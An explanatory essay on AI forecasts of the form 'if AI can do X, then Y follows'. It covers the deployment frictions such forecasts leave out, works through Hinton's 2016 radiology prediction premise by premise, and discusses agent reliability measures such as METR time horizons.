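# Capability-conditional arguments in AI forecasting and the deployment frictions they leave out

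## What capability-conditional arguments are

A capability-conditional argument is a forecast of the form "if AI can do X, then Y will happen", where Y is a consequence for people, firms or governments. Such forecasts are common in writing about AI, both from people who hope for very fast economic growth and from people who fear mass unemployment. They are hard to judge because most of the evidence people offer for them (test scores, demonstrations, new models) concerns X, while much of the disagreement is about whether Y follows and how soon.

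Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made an argument of this kind in 2024. They wrote that if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour, there is roughly an even chance of "explosive" growth by 2100, meaning growth far above recent historical rates. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) places this work at the optimistic end of the economics literature.

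In a well-known 2016 forecast, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, called it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He said that "People should stop training radiologists now". In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on joint work with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan contrasts that advice with projections that radiology will grow for decades.

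Written out, both arguments have the same form:

1. AI will be able to do X by a certain date.
2. If AI can do X, then Y will happen.
3. So Y will happen, at about that date.

The first two lines imply that Y will happen, but they don't establish the date in the third line because the second line contains no date. Hinton gave a date only for the capability. His advice about training made sense only if hospitals would stop needing radiologists soon after software overtook them, and a test of the software provides little evidence about that.

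### The basic terms

A **capability** is what a system can do in tests or demonstrations, whether or not anyone uses it for that. **Deployment** means putting a capability into a product or workflow that people use. **Adoption** is a person's or organisation's decision to use a technology, and **diffusion** is the spread of adoption through an economy or society. For example, a model that finds tumours in a set of stored scans has a capability. A company deploys it by building the model into radiologists' software, and a hospital adopts the software by deciding to use it. The technology diffuses as other hospitals do the same.

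**Deployment friction** is anything that delays, limits or prevents the effects of a capability. Examples include a slow safety approval, a staff that needs retraining, and a legal rule that a doctor must sign every report. The term is neutral, because some frictions are wasteful and others are intentional.

A **general-purpose technology** is one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and leads to further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. Many arguments about how quickly AI will have effects are really about whether AI is a general-purpose technology and, if so, whether it will spread as slowly as earlier ones did.

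### Stages between a capability and its effects

Two schemes for dividing up the path from X to Y are useful here. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, distinguish three stages:

- **Capability existence** begins when a system with the ability in question first exists, probably inside the company that built it.
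- **Operational deployment** begins when widely used products or workflows include the ability, before any broad effect on society.
- **Onset of societal transformation** begins when the ability measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states on a significant scale.

The scheme distinguishes between having a capability, using it, and feeling the effects. It is mainly useful for showing that some apparent disagreements are not real. Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast economic change. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a researcher who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

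The boundaries are less clear in practice. A company may have a capability for some time before outsiders learn of it, and benchmarks can establish narrow skills more easily than broad ones. Sarma and colleagues also warn against assuming that the long gaps seen with earlier technologies will recur, since software spreads quickly and a sufficiently capable system might help deploy itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor use four stages. In the slides, Narayanan gives an example of each stage, a way to measure it and something that limits its speed.

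| Stage | Example | Measure | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same approaches |
| Products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test how much a tool helps its users | Systems that can do a task do not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users take time to learn |
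| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they split both AI development and diffusion into two parts because people who deploy AI for a living already know that development and diffusion are different. Within development, they separate the model from the product. Within diffusion, they separate changes individuals can make alone, such as learning a tool, from changes that many parties have to agree on. Individual habits change slowly but fairly predictably, while institutional reform is much less certain. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising are plain.

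RAND's middle stage covers both products and early adoption, which makes it hard to identify exactly what is delaying a technology. Narayanan and Kapoor's scheme is better for that, but it has no separate stage for the consequence itself, which appears only in the economic indicators beside "adaptation". RAND's scheme is more convenient for putting a date on a forecast.

### The gap between 2047 and 2116

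AI forecasts can differ widely depending on which event they are about. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had recently published in leading AI venues. About 1,700 of them estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey asked 774 when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, which it calls full automation of labour. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations.

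To get these dates, Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. Commentators often call the dates medians, which is imprecise. The dates are now three years old, and the gap between them is more interesting than either date.

In all three editions of the survey that Grace and colleagues compare (2016, 2022 and 2023), the forecast dates for machines being able to do every task and every job were more than sixty years apart. This gap is strange because an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, and the two dates should nearly coincide.

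Both questions carried the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so the later date was not meant to include the time it takes to put machines to work. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless read it that way in their summary, where they describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Elsewhere in the same review, they list the gap among the effects of question framing.

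The respondents may have ignored the instruction. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) mention this possibility in the preprint of the survey, and also suggest that people may think of physical work when they read "occupation" and of mental work when they read "task". The published version omits both suggestions but still mentions two differences in the questionnaire. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the question about occupations came after a series of specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap.

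There are good reasons to suspect the wording. The survey asked some respondents for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and others for the probability of the event by a given year. For the question about all tasks, that change alone moved the 50% date from 17 years away to 34. The date for full automation of labour is also less stable, falling by 48 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys while the date for tasks fell by 13. At 10% probability, the two forecasts are only a decade apart, at 2027 and 2037. Most of the gap therefore comes from the later part of the curves, where there is little data because respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years were usually asked about dates no more than 50 years ahead.

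Wording probably does not explain the whole gap. Its appearance in three surveys suggests that researchers think a job involves more than its list of tasks, and they may be right. But the difference between 2047 and 2116 is not an estimate of how long adoption will take.

Later surveys have not settled the matter. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, ran it again in 2024, but its *FAQ* on methods still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a different panel, surveyed in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this to happen in 2050 if it does. The definition of AGI required a commercially available system that beats nine in ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical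 tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Because the question combines tasks, occupations and availability, we can't tell from the answer which of them made the 2116 date so late.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public, asking about AI capability and its economic effect separately. They presented three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and told respondents that the scenarios described capabilities and that adoption might lag. Each respondent gave a probability for every scenario and then forecast the economy within it. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and the median economist expected annual growth of 3.5% by 2050, compared with 2.5% when no scenario was assumed. Economists were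 very unsure about growth in that scenario, with 80% ranges running from 1% to 7%.

Karger and colleagues then split the disagreement among experts into two parts, one from different views of AI progress and the other from different views of what a given level of progress would do. The second part was larger for long-run outcomes, so experts who agree on line 1 of the argument still disagree widely on line 2. They disagree even though a capability counted as achieved only if AI could match people on cost and reliability, which removes two common frictions from the start.

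### How such an argument can fail

The simplest failure is that AI cannot do X, though more often than not it can do something that resembles X. Narayanan notes that models pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. A forecast about legal work based on the exam result substitutes the ability to pass the exam for the ability to do the work.

An argument can also fail when the capability is real, if X does not lead to Y. The step from X to Y nearly always depends on link premises, which are assumptions the forecaster needs but leaves unstated. Hinton's forecast relied on the premise that hospitals employ radiologists for the part of the job that software would learn to do. According to Narayanan, the profession's expected growth does not seem to come from any identified skill at which radiologists still beat AI. If that is right, the premise about the job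 was wrong, and a better model would not have made the forecast correct.

The predicted consequence can arrive later than the argument assumed. The delay hardly matters for some purposes, but it matters a great deal to a medical student choosing a specialty in 2016, who would be poorly advised by a forecast that is right about 2050 but wrong about 2021.

When a predicted consequence Y has not yet happened, observation alone cannot show whether it is late or will never come, unless the forecaster said in advance how Y should follow and roughly when. Without those details, a defender of the radiology forecast can always answer "not yet" while a critic answers that the link has failed. Even if the argument fails, Y may still be true, since employment in radiology could fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

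The main schools of opinion differ over which of these failures to expect. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects capability to decide the outcome. It predicts that progress will speed up sharply once AI automates AI research, and that this requires adoption by only a few key users, above all the AI developers themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their *guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, expect deployment to decide it. They describe a long causal chain between capability and impact, and they predict slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing fast, because many of the limits lie outside the AI systems. Many economists stress bottlenecks, the steps that hold back total output however fast everything else becomes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the study by Karger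 and colleagues, economists who foresee large gains in capability but growth close to trend cite work that still needs people, shortages of energy and chips, and the years it takes to build a power plant.

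## Writing out the premises a forecast leaves unstated

People who disagree about the step from capability to consequence rarely write it out, so it is hard to see exactly where they disagree. A forecaster can solve this by turning the forecast into a list of checkable claims, specifying first the capability, then the consequence, and then the premises that link them. The forecaster can also give each premise a probability, though this is easy to do badly.

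### Fixing the two ends

A usable statement of a capability specifies the task, the success rate and the cost. "AI reads scans better than radiologists" leaves all three open. The task could be detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays or finding anything a radiologist might find on any scan, and the AI could be a research model or a product that a small hospital can afford. A more precise claim would be that software reports on all the chest X-rays an ordinary hospital takes, with fewer missed findings and fewer false alarms than the hospital's own radiologists, at a lower cost per scan.

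A usable statement of a consequence specifies who it affects, by how much and by when. For example, "US hospitals will employ 20% fewer radiologists in 2031 than in 2016" is easier to disprove than "Radiology is finished", which could be defended against almost any evidence. Without such figures, which may look arbitrary, people end up testing different forecasts. The forum post *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* treats Hinton's 2016 remark as a prediction that deep learning could completely replace radiologists by November 2026, legal requirements aside. Hinton had said that deep learning would do better than radiologists, which is a weaker claim if he meant only at reading images.

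### Listing the link premises

A reader can find a forecast's unstated premises by assuming that the date has arrived and the capability exists exactly as described, but the predicted consequence has not happened. The reader then writes down every explanation that comes to mind. Each explanation points to something the forecaster took for granted. Since people only think of obstacles they know about, it also helps to go through the common kinds of deployment friction.

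| Kind of friction | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Technical integration | Does the system work with the data, equipment and software that users already have? |
| Organisational change | Whose job or routine has to change, and who does the work the system leaves over? |
| Law and liability | Who must approve the use, and who pays when the system is wrong? |
| Physical inputs | What equipment, energy, sites and operating staff have to grow along with it? |
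| Demand | If the task becomes cheaper, how much more of it will people want? |
| Political resistance | Who stands to lose, and can they slow or stop the change? |

Law and political resistance are separate entries because forecasters can see existing rules in advance, while a strike or a new ban may come only after the technology starts to hurt someone. Other kinds of friction overlap. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, notes that the clinical trials behind a new treatment often involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. The law requires trials, but relaxing it would not make a slow disease progress faster.

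Each predicted consequence needs its own list of premises. The San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 radiologic technologists, the staff who take X-rays and CT scans. O'Donnell and Jones (2026) report in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that this is roughly 600 fewer than a labour market of that size would normally have. The shortage is a serious obstacle if the forecast is that AI will get patients their results sooner, because software can't read a scan that nobody has taken, but it is no obstacle if the forecast is that hospitals will need fewer radiologists.

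### Hinton's forecast written out

The economist Joshua Gans, who was present when Hinton spoke in 2016, distinguishes Hinton's prediction about the diagnostic task, which was within his expertise, from his advice about training, which depended on much outside it. Hinton also hedged the date in The New Republic's fuller quotation: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

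Even the ten-year version covers too short a period to support the advice. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons*, American doctors spend four years in medical school and then three to nine in hospital residency. Someone who started medical school in 2016 could not have begun practising before 2023. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* (2025) puts the average radiologist's career at about 35 years, so advice to that student needed a forecast of demand into the 2050s.

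With the missing premises written in, the argument from better image reading to an end of training looks roughly like this:

1. Software that beats radiologists in tests also beats them on the scans an ordinary hospital produces (technical integration).
2. The software covers most of what radiologists look for (technical integration).
3. Regulators, insurers and payers allow it to report without a physician (law and liability).
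4. Reading images is most of the job, or hospitals can give the rest of the job to someone else (organisational change).
5. Cheaper reading does not lead doctors to order many more scans (demand).
6. The radiologists already in practice are enough to cover the transition (physical inputs, in the form of trained staff).
7. Nobody with the power to block the change does so (political resistance).

Hinton stated only the sixth, in the remark about having plenty of radiologists.

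### Which premises failed

The capability arrived quickly, at least in a narrow form. Mousa recounts in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that CheXNet, a model released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists. By 2026, Knowable Magazine was describing AI as matching or exceeding physicians' performance, and it credited Hinton with foreseeing this.

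The technical premises held up less well. Mousa found that most radiology models look for a single finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of the scans that US hospitals perform. Reliability is also a problem, because accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals. Broader models may fix the coverage problem, as Mousa acknowledges.

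The number of AI products is a poor guide to whether medicine can do without radiologists, as Hinton's prescription required. By the end of 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, had authorised 1,430 devices that use AI, 331 of them in 2025 alone. Of the total, 1,094 were for radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. But nearly all of the 1,430 went through a streamlined procedure. Mousa explains that under it, the maker of a tool that assists a physician only has to match products already on the market. Software that works without a physician faces a much harder test. Among other things, it must reject any scan that is blurry or outside its competence. The count of authorised devices therefore mostly reflects tools that help radiologists.

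Approval alone would not be enough. Mousa reports that malpractice insurers now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, pay for a radiology study only if a physician makes the final read. One exception is IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. It works without a physician, and its vendor promises to compensate clinics for losses from its errors if they use it as directed. So the legal premise can hold for a narrow task when the vendor accepts liability.

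The premise about the job also failed, although the evidence is thinner than its frequent repetition suggests. The usual figure comes from a 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals, who spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and so on. A reader commenting on Mousa's article objects that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read images, so the share must be far higher for them. Even so, software able to do all the reading at those three hospitals would have left almost two-thirds of the radiologists' hours untouched.

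The clearest historical warning concerns demand. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, productivity at Vancouver General rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year, but radiologists kept their jobs. Across the US, imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, partly because results came back sooner and doctors found new uses for fast scans. Economists call demand elastic when it responds this strongly to a fall in price or waiting time.

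Radiologists did not turn out to be plentiful. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* covers a Yale School of Medicine study that counted 34,328 practising radiologists in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022, an increase from 11.1 to only 11.5 per 100,000 people. According to the American College of Radiology, the share of radiologists leaving the profession each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022. Imaging also grew faster than the workforce. These trends had little to do with AI, and a forecaster could have asked about them in 2016.

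Political resistance to AI remains largely untested. Narayanan describes radiologists as enthusiastic adopters, which is plausible while the tools help them and the law protects their position.

Radiology employment has grown, contrary to what Hinton's advice implied. Training programmes offered 1,449 radiology residency positions in 2025, up from 1,090 in 2010. Christoph Herpfer, an economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, says the number of active radiologists has grown by about 10% over the past ten years. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reports that the radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system, grew by 55% after the forecast, to more than 400. Recruiters had 7,469 open radiology posts in May 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counts fewer radiologists than the medical databases do, projects that jobs will grow from 28,700 in 2025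 to 29,600 in 2035, a rise of 3%, the same rate as for all occupations.

These figures are enough to reject the consequence as of 2026. They do not show that AI creates work for radiologists, because the population aged and more people gained health insurance over the same years. AI has also had limited opportunity to have an effect, since a 2024 investigation estimated that only 48% of radiologists used it at all. The often-cited growth of 25.7% to 40.3% from 2023 to 2055 is a projection of supply based on residency places and the rates at which radiologists leave, so it does not measure how many radiologists hospitals will want.

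### Hinton's later view, and what is still in dispute

Hinton has since given two rather different accounts of the mistake. In a 2025 email to Lohr, he wrote that the 2016 statement was too broad, that it concerned only image analysis, and that it was wrong on timing but not direction. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises a conversation in which Hinton put the error at about a factor of three, which would move the date from 2021 to around 2031.

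In June 2026 Hinton went further, calling his radiology forecast a "bad prediction" in an interview for Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026) and naming two faulty premises. He had assumed that demand for scans would stay constant, and he had based his picture of the job on a former student who disliked dealing with people and had become a radiologist who only interpreted scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but does not know whether there will be more radiologists or fewer.

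Whether the job losses are late or will never come depends on which premise has done most to protect radiologists, and people who run hospitals disagree about that. Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, says that AI could replace a great many radiologists today, and hospital leaders who agree name regulation as the obstacle. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* replies that AI is not ready to do so in any meaningful or scalable way. If Katz is right, a change in the rules could bring on the job losses within a few years, but it would have much less effect if demand and the rest of radiologists' work matter more.

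The appeal to demand is weaker than it looks, because more scans mean more work for radiologists only while each scan takes some of a radiologist's time. That was true after digitisation and is still true with the tools hospitals use now. If software came to read nearly all scans alone, as Hinton expects, extra scans would give radiologists more work only through the consultations and procedures that follow. Hinton's own counter-example is the call centre, where lower costs would not make customers complain much more often, so AI would replace the staff.

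Someone could have drawn up most of this list early on. *Prediction Machines*, a book written after the 2016 talk, named five roles that would remain for people in medical imaging, at least in the short and medium term, including choosing the image and overriding the machine. It left open whether radiologists or some other profession would fill them. Radiology is only one occupation, and it has unusually strong legal protection, so the failure of Hinton's premises there does not show that similar premises fail for translators or programmers.

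### Attaching probabilities

If the consequence requires every premise on the list, its probability by that route is the probability that all of them hold together. For three premises A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The second figure must be the probability of B given A, that is, in a world where A has turned out true. This may be very different from the probability of B today.

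Suppose a forecast depends on five premises, each with a probability of 0.8. If the premises are independent, meaning that the truth of one doesn't change the probability of the others, the probability that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The forecast is then more likely to be wrong than right, even though each premise is probably true.

Now suppose the premises have a shared cause. In radiology this might be a government that decides to promote automated reading and therefore changes the approval rules, limits liability and pays for the reports. Let the cause be present with probability 0.6. Each premise has a probability of 0.97 if it is present and 0.545 if it is absent. Taken alone, each premise still has a probability of 0.8, because 0.6 × 0.97 + 0.4 × 0.545 = 0.8. But the chain as a whole now comes to

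0.6 × 0.97⁵ + 0.4 × 0.545⁵ ≈ 0.515 + 0.019 ≈ 0.53

The forecast has gone from unlikely to slightly more likely than not, although nobody has changed their mind about any single premise, because each premise that holds is evidence that the shared cause is present. The first premise has a probability of 0.80, the second has 0.85 once the first has held, and the fifth has 0.94 once the other four have. A forecaster who writes down 0.8 for all five has used unconditional probabilities for the last four, when each should be conditional on the earlier premises holding.

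Dependence between steps can also make the simple product of their probabilities too high. For example, rapid success at an early step may provoke regulation that makes a later one harder.

### A ten-step forecast and the multiple-stage fallacy

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) carried out this kind of calculation with ten steps, giving each a probability conditional on the earlier ones. They wrote the paper for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and used the contest's definition of AGI, which is roughly AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They took this to include deployment at scale. Self-driving vehicles that automated every driving job would not qualify.

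| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
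| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%.

The standard objection to such estimates is that they commit the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a forecaster can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a moderate probability. For example, the forecaster may use today's probability for a late stage instead of the probability given that the earlier stages succeeded. Some stages may also be avoidable because another route leads to the same result. And people tend to avoid figures like 0.98 even when those figures are correct, a small error at one stage that becomes large when compounded over ten.

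Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection. They concede that multiplying ten probabilities will nearly always give a low number, and they defend themselves on the first two counts. On conditional probabilities, they say they assumed much cheaper chips and much faster construction of chip factories and power plants than they would otherwise expect. They also assumed higher risks of war and regulation, because they thought people would be frightened when AGI was close. On alternative routes, they reply that they kept the steps generic, firmly assuming only that the AI will run on transistor chips made in expensive factories.

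Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' reply on conditional probabilities is fair, since they adjusted in both directions, but AI progress itself remains the main candidate for a shared cause. If the algorithms came early, there would be more years left to build robots and chip factories, and the AI might help design both. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered this but doubted that AI would rapidly speed up hardware progress, because chips are already close to physical limits. A reader who disagrees would have reason to raise several of the ten figures at once. Their reply on alternative routes is less convincing for the second step. It is doubtful that AI has to learn faster than people, because a system that learned a skill slowly could still be copied many times.

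The table is useful even to someone who rejects the total, because it shows which disagreements affect the total most. Removing all five possible derailments raises it only to about 1.1%, whereas treating the running-cost step as certain raises it to 2.5%. For the total to reach 10%, the geometric mean of the ten steps' probabilities would have to be 0.79, compared with 0.58 in the original. For it to reach 45%, the judges' upper figure, the mean would have to be 0.92.

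## Checking whether the tested ability holds in real use

Nearly every AI forecast assumes that a system that does well in tests will do about as well at work. This assumption held only partly in radiology, because a model that reads one hospital's scans accurately can do much worse on another's. Test tasks are often tidier than real ones, and a test score is usually an average over single attempts, which gives little idea of whether the system would succeed at the same task again. **Reliability** is how consistently a system succeeds across repeated tries and small changes in the task or setting.

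### Two systems with the same score

Suppose two AI agents (systems that take actions, such as running code or changing a booking) each score 70% on a test of 100 tasks. One always succeeds at the same 70 tasks and fails at the other 30, while the other has a 30% chance of failing any task each time it tries. Narayanan draws this distinction in *What will be left for us to work on?* He considers the consistent agent great for deployment, since a company can give it the 70 tasks it can do, and calls the erratic one "pretty useless". None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these two kinds of agent.

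Repeating the test would distinguish a consistent agent from an erratic one with the same average score. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, one agent always solves the same 70, while the other has a 70% chance of solving each task on any attempt. If each agent tries every task five times, the consistent one gets 70 tasks right all five times, while the erratic one does so on only about 17, because 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17.

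Real agents fall somewhere in between. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, gives an example. On software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's repeated runs in which 83% of the sets were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. So a good part of what looks like bad luck in an average score is a stable difference between tasks. A company can take advantage of that only if it knows in advance which tasks the agent can do.

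### The Princeton reliability study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) measures reliability separately from accuracy. It uses four dimensions of reliability taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result every time? | Five runs of each task |
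| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change a little? | Reworded instructions, changed data formats, random tool failures |
| Predictability, including calibration | Can it tell when it has probably failed? | The agent's confidence in its work, compared with the result |
| Operational safety | How much harm do its failures do? | A language model's search for broken rules, such as a wrong refund |

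The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, many of which need web browsing and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the group used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

Each task's score for consistency of results is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that the agent always or never solves scores 1, and one that it solves half the time scores 0. Over many runs, the consistent agent in the example above would score 1 and the erratic one 0.16, even though they are equally accurate.

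Accuracy rose steeply over the roughly two years between the oldest and newest models, but Narayanan puts the gain in overall reliability at only five to ten percentage points. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Calibration improved noticeably, so an agent that reports 80% confidence is now more likely to be right about 80% of the time. On GAIA, however, agents did not get better at telling their own successes from their failures, and some of the newest got worse. If agents could accurately flag their likely failures, people deploying them could check far less of their work.

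These results support the claim that accuracy and reliability can diverge, but the size of the gap depends on how Rabanser and colleagues built their index. Part of the consistency score measures whether an agent takes similar actions in a similar order and uses similar resources each time. That may matter to an auditor, but probably not to a customer who wants the right refund. They used only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and the newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors.

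### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested those successors on much simpler tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and the questions in a family need the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of a family's four questions four times.

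The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% and 92.4%.

Random failures would have produced a larger drop. If each answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, Astra would have got all 16 right only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). It did better because it mostly failed the same few questions every time. That makes it look like the consistent agent, but its failures would be hard to foresee from its performance on other versions of the same task. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, depending on the model, had only one problem question, and the model answered the other three correctly on all six tries.

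The exam overstates how often models fail at ordinary easy tasks, because its makers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Volunteers or staff working individually with pen and paper answered 90.8% of the sampled questions correctly, so the best models beat a typical person on a single try. Kelly and colleagues did not measure how consistent one person is over 16 tries. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, a weakness that matters much more for a forecast about warehouse robots than for one about contracts.

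### Small errors over many steps

Even a small error rate per step can cause many long jobs to fail. Suppose a job has 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and errors at different steps are independent. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% of such jobs. At 99.9% per step, it will finish 95%. The two per-step rates differ by less than one percentage point, which could easily be too small a gap to detect with a benchmark of single steps.

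METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how success falls as tasks get longer. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying experts to do it. An agent then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes an expert two hours.

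In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. GPT-5, which METR added that August, reached 2 hours 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

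The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous forum writer, found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

### From 50% to 99%

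Few employers would accept a coin-flip chance of success on unattended work, so a forecast usually needs the horizon at some higher rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate it. He assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task, counted in human time. The 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The horizon for a success rate p is

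T(p) = T(50%) × ln p / ln 0.5

which makes the 80% horizon about 0.32 of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about 0.014 of it.

The data depart from this model. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while Ord's model predicts about three times. Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, in which the failure rate can rise or fall as a task goes on, and found that it fell for every model. Ord accepted this and withdrew the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. In Hamilton's version, the ratio in the formula above has an exponent of 1/k, where k = 1 gives the constant rate and AI agents cluster around k = 0.6. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the two models give very different answers:

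| Success rate needed | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

Neither 99% figure is very reliable. Ord notes that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks.

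It is also unclear whether agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. If some tasks are riskier per minute than others, the average curve will flatten at long durations even when each task has a constant failure rate, because the successes at those lengths come mostly from the safer tasks. Zhao proves that curves of the usual kind can fit either explanation. A company would want to know which is right, since it can choose safer tasks but can't do much about a risk all tasks share.

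Zhao also tested whether steps keep the same success rate in a longer job. In four experiments on two open models, doubling the number of requested steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Longer lists in the instructions seem to have caused much of the drop. The 99% in the fifty-step calculation may therefore be too high if it comes from tests of short jobs.

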